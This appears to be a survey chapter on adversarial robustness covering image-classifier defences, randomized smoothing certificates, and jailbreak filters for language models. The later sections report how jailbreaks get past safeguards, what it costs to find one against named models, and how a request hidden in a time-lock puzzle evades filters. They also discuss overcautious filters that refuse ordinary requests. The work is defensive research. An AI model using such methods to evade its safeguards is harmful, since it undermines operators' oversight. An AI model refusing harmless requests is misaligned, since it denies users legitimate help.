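The defence first changes the input to imitate human vision. The human eye makes constant small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution, so people classify many slightly different views of an object. The defence makes copies of a CIFAR image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and enlarges them all to the same size. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. A network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs then trains on the four copies stacked as 12 colour channels instead of 3.

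A network's own layers can also supply the votes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer. When they attacked the final answer, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted the correct class. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on late ones. But each attack targeted a single layer, so the test could not show whether one change might fool many layers together. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack on three randomly chosen networks had exposed the same gap in testing two years earlier.

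The defence combines the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax. In an ordinary average of logits, one badly fooled layer can outweigh all the others. CrossMax limits each layer's influence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that class.
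3. Give each class its median score across the members, or its third-highest score when the members are layers of one network.

Suppose two members score "cat" and "dog" at (5, 2) and (4, 2), and an attacker has pushed a third to (0, 20). The averages are 3 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", so "dog" wins. Step 1 changes the scores to (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). Step 2 has no effect, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

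The strongest version applied CrossMax again to three such networks. The table shows its accuracy at 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which uses two attacks.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Headline robust accuracy | Accuracy after both attacks | Adversarially trained record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% | 42.67% |

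With a little adversarial training, the headline figures rose to 78.13% and 51.28%, which would have been records on both datasets.

The headline figures appear to come from classifying the attack's final images a second time. With new random shifts and noise, some images that had fooled the system no longer did. AutoAttack's own figure on CIFAR-100 was 37.32%, which is below the record. The CIFAR-10 test used only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way.

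### Why readable attacks looked like evidence

Attacks on this defence produced recognisable pictures, whereas attacks on an ordinary network usually look like noise. With a much larger budget of 128/255, attacks turned a cloud into a snowy mountain and split a pear into two apples by adding an edge down its middle. Following the gradients from a plain grey square also produced recognisable objects of the chosen class.

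Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. This is reasonable, because if the only way to get an image classified as an apple is to draw an apple on it, small changes should not fool the classifier. Gradients that produce recognisable apples also seem unlikely to be broken, so the pictures appeared to rule out gradient masking.

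However, their own experiments also produced recognisable pictures from seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have almost no robustness. The attack built each change from layers at many resolutions and added noise and random shifts during the search. Searching at several resolutions favours broad shapes, and random shifts cancel out fine patterns that work only in one exact position. An attack on the defence passes through the same resolutions, noise and shifts, so it should favour readable changes whether or not other small changes would also fool the system. Robustness depends on every change within the budget, not only on those that one search finds.

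The voting rule CrossMax is a further reason for doubt. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it on an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training, using attacks of size 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 4% with a plain median, 22% with CrossMax, and 0% with CrossMax's two subtractions in reverse order. Only the voting rule changed, so the extra 18 points came entirely from it. The rule might make the ensemble more resistant to attack, or it might only give the attacker worse gradients.

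The rule does make gradients less useful, because a median or third-highest score depends on only one or two members at a time and its gradient carries little information about the rest. When the attacker changes the score that counts, another member's score can take its place, and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this moving target as an advantage, but it hampers gradient attacks even when a single change to the input could fool most of the members.

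They did check for masking by replacing the third step of CrossMax with a plain average. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, accuracy under attack fell from 57.81%, when each class received its second-highest score, to 39.06% with the average. They reasoned that accidental masking would have caused a larger drop. But both versions still had random noise and shifts, which can also mislead an attack.

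### The 2024 attack and the reply

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr tested the defence three months later in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They found severe gradient masking, caused by the randomness and by the way the system combines its members. They reported that standard adaptive techniques, including repeated rounds of PGD, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

That first result was wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to the code that linked the rounds. Each round kept its change within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after all 20. At that size, an attack can hide the picture under noise. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake.

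The corrected evaluation still found that most of the claimed robustness was missing. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence may add a little robustness, since an ordinary network scores roughly 0%, but adversarial training achieves far more.

Fort objects that the attack targeted a quick public demonstration of the defence. He reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, under a correctly limited adaptive attack, for a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a larger network. Even if this figure holds, it is less than half of the 48% first claimed and about half of the record for adversarially trained models.

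His other objection is that some successful attacks also fool people. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people saw the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain, just as the model did. Such images made up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked. A similar share on CIFAR-100 would explain only a small part of the drop from 48% to 14%. Two images with a restricted choice of answers are not enough to show that the share is larger for this defence.

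## Noise and voting with a proof

An attack on a randomised network or an ensemble may fail because the defence is robust or because the attack is weak. Randomised smoothing also uses noise and a vote, but in a way that allows a proof. For each image, the defender calculates a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the classifier's answer, whatever the method of attack.

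Smoothing is a wrapper that fits around any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.25, the noise typically shifts a value by about 64 of its 255 brightness steps, far more than an attacker is usually allowed to change it.

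Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues introduced smoothing as a provable defence, and Bai Li and colleagues improved the guarantee. Both teams proved smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote alone.

### Certifying one image

Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling.

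1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common answer, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of A, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64. The confidence correction is small when there are many votes. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to A, the correction lowers p from 0.9 to about 0.897 and the radius from about 0.64 to 0.63.

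This procedure is still in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), from November, follows the same steps with 10,000 votes.

### Why the proof works

Suppose f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as A. The other 10% could lie anywhere, so the proof assumes they lie in the worst possible place.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker adds a change δ, the centre of the cloud moves to x + δ. The most harmful f makes its mistakes at points that are rare in the original cloud but common in the moved one. At a point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

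exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²))

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, then implies that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and another class beyond it.

For 10% of the original cloud to lie beyond this boundary, it must be 1.28σ from x, which is 0.64 when σ = 0.5. If the attacker moves the image by exactly 0.64, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. After any shorter move, A still has a majority. In general, A's share of the vote after the change is at least

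Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For a change of length 0.4, this is 68%.

The proof makes no assumption about f beyond its vote share. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result, and it holds even if the attacker knows the weights and σ.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved without more information about f. For any change larger than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer once smoothed. For a two-class linear classifier, R equals the distance to the decision boundary. Other classifiers may be much more robust than their certificates guarantee. Cohen and colleagues constructed one whose smoothed answer never changes, although its certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

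### How far the certificates reach

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, apart from the 0.1% chance of a sampling error on each image, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

The number of votes limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the defender can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million.

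Adding noise is therefore a more practical way to reach larger radii, but it also obscures the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images and measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
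| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros in the top row come from the limit on votes, since 3.81 × 0.25 is only 0.95.

### Removing the noise before classification

An ordinary classifier does badly on images this noisy. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues avoided retraining it by placing a denoiser in front, a method called denoised smoothing:

f(x + η) = classifier(denoise(x + η))

The proof still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together form a single base classifier. But the custom denoisers were not good enough to match the results of Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 33%, compared with their 49%.

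Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71.1% using an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier, with no further training. As in DiffPure, the model works on an image multiplied by √α, plus noise of variance 1 − α. The defender finds the time step at which

(1 − α)/α = σ²

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. The defender then multiplies the noisy image by √α and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. DiffPure needs about 100 runs and has no certificate.

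A single pass through the diffusion model gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the usual many-step process gives a sharper one but can invent details that belong to another class. Carlini and colleagues suggested that each step destroys information by adding fresh noise. Their test of a sampler that added no fresh noise supports this. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% with a single pass to 73.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

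They also found that diffusion models beat custom denoisers because of their training on the full range of noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a model trained only on that noise level gave 60.1% accuracy, while one trained on the full range gave 72.3%.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models sometimes estimate the noise incorrectly and leave the image slightly wrong. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle these errors by applying adversarial training to the noise. They drew random noise, altered it with one gradient step to increase the classifier's loss, denoised the resulting image, and trained the classifier on it. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 46.6%, from 42.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

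Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a different noise level σ for each image, because some images tolerate more noise than others. An attacker might alter the image so that the system picks a different σ, which would invalidate the proof, so they also smooth the component that chooses σ and certify its choice. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the choice of σ and for the classification, and the two chances of error add up. They also checked their proofs with the Lean computer proof system.

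The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The clean accuracy is for the model used at radius 1.0.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 38% | 33% | 14% | 6% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 77.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
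| Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The highest figures are also the least certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues ran certification on only 100 ImageNet images. Their 74% at radius 0.5 has a margin of error of about nine points. The fine-tuned version of Carlini and colleagues' method scored 68% on the same test, so the gain is six images.

Sun and colleagues' method improved on earlier methods that vary the noise, but not on fixed noise. When they ran Carlini and colleagues' method with σ fixed at 0.5, it certified 64.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, more than their own method certified at either radius. Varying the noise helped more on CIFAR-10, but only at large radii.

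### What smoothing costs

Certifying an image takes thousands of forward passes. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for an image from CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet. The diffusion method processes about 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images a second, so 100,000 votes take about two minutes. With 10,000 votes, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing and 23 seconds for their own method.

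A service that needs only an answer, without a radius, can use far fewer votes. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds. The system abstained on 12% of images and got 65% right.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification, using a linear approximation of the network near each input. The original proof relies on votes from the real network, so a certificate based on an approximation is valid only if the approximation error is also bounded.

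Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate on its own, 82.8% after smoothing with σ = 0.25, and 60.0% with σ = 1.0.

Another kind of certified network avoids sampling, and with it any sampling error. In *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, so the gap between the top two scores gives a certified radius in a single pass. The largest network has two billion parameters, but on ImageNet it certified only 22.4% of images at radius 1.0, with 41.0% clean accuracy. LipNeXt comes closer to the fine-tuned diffusion method on CIFAR-10, where its best network certified 55.8% of images at radius 0.42, compared with 65.5% at radius 0.5 for the diffusion method.

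### The choice of norm

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee in L2, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget is in L∞. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, the change has an L2 length of

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74

An L2 certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover every L∞ change of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, and most certificates don't reach that far. Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.75, while the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. An L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to L∞ changes of only about 2.3/255.

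The mismatch is more obvious in larger images. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening every value by one step out of 255 is a change of length 1.52. This would probably not affect the classifier, but a certificate of radius 1.5 does not cover it.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image's width and height double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the defender can double σ and certify twice the radius. But the L2 length of a fixed change to every pixel also doubles, so the L∞ guarantee stays the same.

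Other kinds of noise give guarantees in other norms. For L1 changes of total size 1.0 on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* lists earlier certified accuracies of 59.4% with uniform noise and 38.8% with Laplace noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the proof, in which the guarantee depends on how far an attack can shift the distribution of the noisy inputs, and applies it to attackers who change training labels instead of pictures.

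### Attacks outside the guarantee

A theorem rules out any attack that changes the smoothed classifier's answer within the certified radius, unless the code has a bug or the sampling was unlucky. Otherwise, an attack reported to "break" a certified defence must do something the theorem doesn't cover, such as make a larger change, limit the change in a different norm, rotate the picture, or fool the base classifier without the vote. These attacks can matter a great deal in practice, but they don't disprove the certificate.

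An attacker can also produce a wrong answer that has a certificate, because a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same near the submitted image, not that it is correct. Suppose a clean image of a cat has a certified radius of 0.64, and an attacker wants an altered version that the system labels "dog" with a radius of 1.16. With σ = 0.5, that requires a 99% vote for "dog". The two certified regions cannot overlap, because the smoothed classifier gives each image only one answer, so the attacker must move the image by at least 0.64 + 1.16 = 1.80. An attacker who is free to change the image that much can produce such an image, and a user who sees only the altered version may take the large radius as a sign of safety.

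Attackers can also exploit the sampling. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius may leave the correct class with just over half the votes. The exact smoothed classifier would still be right, but Cohen and colleagues warn that a system that takes 100 votes will usually abstain. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a clear lead.

The 0.1% error limit also applies to each prediction separately, so an attacker who resubmits a borderline image gets more chances of a wrong answer, as with DiffPure.

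### Noise and votes without the procedure

Two earlier defences, by Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong in 2017 and Xuanqing Liu and colleagues in 2018, resembled smoothing but had no proof. To claim a certified radius, a defender needs a noise distribution that the theorem covers, enough independent votes, a lower bound on the winning class's probability, and a rule for abstaining when that bound is too low. A high vote share in a small sample is not enough to support the claim.

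The proof also depends on the kind of randomness. The noisy copies of an image before and after an attack overlap, so f must treat many of the same images in the same way. DRIFT instead picks one of four fixed filters at random. An attacked image and its original will generally produce two entirely different sets of four filtered images, so the votes on one set guarantee nothing about the votes on the other.

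DIGN adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 but returns a single random prediction. Its reported accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.5 is 82.22%. Even if a vote and the certification procedure were added, 100,000 unanimous votes could certify a radius of at most 0.38, so the theorem could not support the accuracy claim at 0.5.

The name "randomized smoothing" can mislead. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, use it for a defence that adds a vector chosen to suit the classifier and the data. They prove that this defence and an L2 version of the fast gradient sign method are the best responses to each other if the decision boundary is flat near every input. The defence can be optimal even if it adds the same vector to every image, with no randomness. It takes no vote and provides no certified radius for an individual image.

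## Classifiers that filter the inputs and outputs of language models

A certified radius requires a distance between inputs, but no distance between two texts tracks how much they differ in harmfulness. Changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, and two prompts with no words in common can mean the same thing. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get round its safeguards. Many developers therefore add a filter, a separate classifier that scores the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks any text that scores too high.

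A filter is a detector, so it has the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The attacker again needs a prompt that both passes the filter and gets a useful answer from the model.

Attacks on language models have no perturbation budget, so the attacker may write anything. Tramèr's theorem relating detection to classification depends on a distance between inputs, so it does not apply. Evaluators have to measure the harm in the answer, which comes in degrees. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, count how many key details an answer shares with those of a model without safeguards. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. A novice attempting a complicated process needs many good answers in a row, which a universal jailbreak can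 provide. Without one, a novice with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time.

Text is also discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust a word slightly along a gradient the way they can adjust a pixel value. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that skilled people still often beat algorithms at attacking language models, although algorithms beat people at attacking image classifiers.

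Most attackers can only send queries to a hosted service. Its operator can watch for accounts that keep triggering the filter, much as query monitors do for image classifiers, and ban them. The operator can also retrain the filter after a successful attack, so the attacker may have to start again.

### Anthropic's 2025 design

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, build their filter from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

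1. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for every category.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks.
4. The developers add harmless prompts and answers to limit false alarms, then train language models to classify the whole collection.

To cover a new threat, they edit the list and generate new data.

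The 2025 design has two classifiers. One receives only the prompt and the other only the answer. Users see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to act before the answer is complete. After each token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer the first time this estimate passes a threshold. Nothing can undo a stop, so the highest estimate so far decides the outcome. Training therefore shifts gradually towards that maximum:

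p = (1 − ω) · current estimate + ω · highest estimate so far, with ω rising from 0 to 1

Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then has a gradient.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One had seemed to, but it depended on a fault in the deployment software, not a weakness in the classifiers. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success is little evidence of how well a usable filter would work.

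A lighter version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, while the model's own training blocked 14%. Those attacks did not adapt to the filter. A public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test of the approach. According to Anthropic's web announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 339 people who passed at least one of the challenge's eight levels together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

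### The 2026 redesign

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced the main weaknesses to scoring prompts and answers separately, since some answers look harmless without the prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. The old input classifier could do this without special training, but running it on answers too increased the system's compute use by 50%.

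Putting a smaller classifier in front of the large one reduced the total computation. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the large one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be strict. The small classifier used about a third as much computation per exchange as the large one, which handled about 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total computation.

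The final version replaces that first stage with a linear probe, which reuses the activations ψ that the language model computes anyway:

score at token t = W·ψₜ + b

Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token cannot cause a whole answer to be flagged. Another problem is that the training labels describe complete exchanges. Two answers may share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that opening. They therefore weight each position's error in proportion to exp(average score / τ). With τ = 1, a position scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. The probe can then give the opening a low score almost without penalty, but a confident false alarm on a harmless answer is still penalised heavily.

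A probe on a language model with 27 billion parameters needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the decision on that traffic is based on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe's predictions correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' predictions did with each other, which helps to explain why the combination did better than either part alone.

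The table compares the four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a single attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
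| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's figure of an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, suggests. The 0.38% comes from a different version of the classifiers and a sample of only 5,000 conversations. The comparison in the table shows a fall of about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

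The evidence on robustness is even weaker. The new system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with about 3.7 expected at the oldest system's rate. If the two systems were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, a gap at least this favourable to the new one would appear about 15% of the time. The guarded models, half of the test questions and the rewards also changed between the first test and the last.

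Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. An earlier test of the two-stage cascade, with almost three times as many queries, also found none. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The smaller test of the final system is therefore weak evidence that it has no universal jailbreak.

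### Tests by outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so finding them no longer depends only on human skill.

Jailbreaking nevertheless takes more work than it used to. For some kinds of request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. More capable models were hardly more resistant, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. Davies credits engineering investment for the gains.

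In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the non-profit research group FAR.AI (2026) ran the same automated attacks on four leading models. It estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 would cost less than $300, and defeating Grok's defences against cyber misuse would cost $24. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These estimates cover all of a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse. They also assume an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI held some attacks back.

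Published research defences have a much worse record. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. As in the earlier studies of image defences, the designers had tested their defences with fixed collections of old attacks or with general-purpose attacks that weren't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

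### A limit from cryptography

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no efficient filter can recognise every harmful prompt.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computation to open. In the best-known kind, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Knowing the primes allows a shortcut. With n = 77 and t = 20, a solver needs 20 squarings, but someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2²⁰ with 16, which takes only four squarings. Real puzzles use an n far too large to factor. The proof hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter does not.

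The theorem has four main premises:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its weights or internal workings.
- Harmless prompts vary enough for a disguised one to pass among them.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose, and it opens such puzzles and obeys what it finds.

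Under these conditions the filter cannot distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones, so if it accepts nearly all innocent prompts, it also accepts nearly all the harmful ones.

The last premise matters most in practice. The theorem proves that such models can exist, but not that any commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived attacks have often foreshadowed real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Such precedents are a good reason not to promise complete protection, but they can't be used to estimate how often a particular filter will fail.

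A second theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as it might be in a long business plan that subtly disadvantages some customers. When the harm is easy to recognise, an output filter can block the answer even if the prompt looked innocent.

The results also allow for safeguards that use the model's internal workings, or for judgement trained into the model. The probe in Anthropic's final system uses internal activations, so the theorem on prompt filters does not rule it out, though there is no proof that it works. The theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. But such a filter would need about as much compute as the model, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who could trust it would still need the untrusted model.

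### Prevention or a higher price

Neither the tests nor the theory supports the claim that filters prevent every attack. The case for filters is that they make attacks slower, more expensive and less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on Claude Opus 4, which normally answers 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two jailbreaks of the kind the 2025 design was vulnerable to, it scored 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak could preserve more of the model's ability.

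Failed attempts also expose the attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries against the first and 50 against the second for an even chance of one success. An operator who investigates repeated alarms has time to step in. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge didn't risk being stopped this way. The classifiers stayed the same all week, and participants could see from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, which a novice would struggle to judge.

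Filters that make jailbreaks more expensive to find protect less once someone has found one. A universal jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find can be shared for almost nothing, so its usefulness depends on how soon the operator notices it and retrains the filter. Attackers can also switch to a model with downloadable weights, which they can run without a filter. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading model of this kind gave a forbidden answer to 44% of 1,849 test prompts. Every leading closed model did so for under 16%, and the best two for under 1%.

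Overcautious filters also make the service worse for ordinary users. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic widened the "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the filter. When the filter is triggered, the system switches to a less capable model. An update in August cut these switches by about 85% for biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An operator can evidently correct an overcautious filter within weeks, but until then many people with harmless questions got answers from a weaker model.

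If filters only make attacks harder, counting every bypass as a total failure is misleading. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which, according to SecurityBrief UK, is based partly on how much capability the attacker gains and how broadly. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of the later Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether anyone has found a less severe one.

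A filter that takes hours of expert work to defeat will stop most casual misuse, but it offers much less protection against a well-funded group, for which $14,000 is a small expense.

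## How a new defence claim is checked

Once the designers of a defence publish their paper and code, anyone can audit the claim. The auditor first checks the paper for reported numbers that no defence could produce, then runs the code, finds out how the attack gets its gradients, and attacks the complete system. A defence called Sabre went through all these checks in the spring of 2024, and one line of code had caused the fault in its original evaluation.

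Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented Sabre at IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference. Sabre filters each input to remove noise and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

### Numbers that cannot be right

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found several warning signs in the Sabre paper alone. For example, it reported about 93% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, but an attacker with that budget can turn every image flat grey, which limits a ten-class classifier to 10% accuracy.

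Accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the original input unchanged. Yet with Sabre, accuracy on a set of spoken commands was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, so an attacked recording can come out cleaner than the original. That may be why their attack helped the classifier, but a competent attack would not have raised accuracy.

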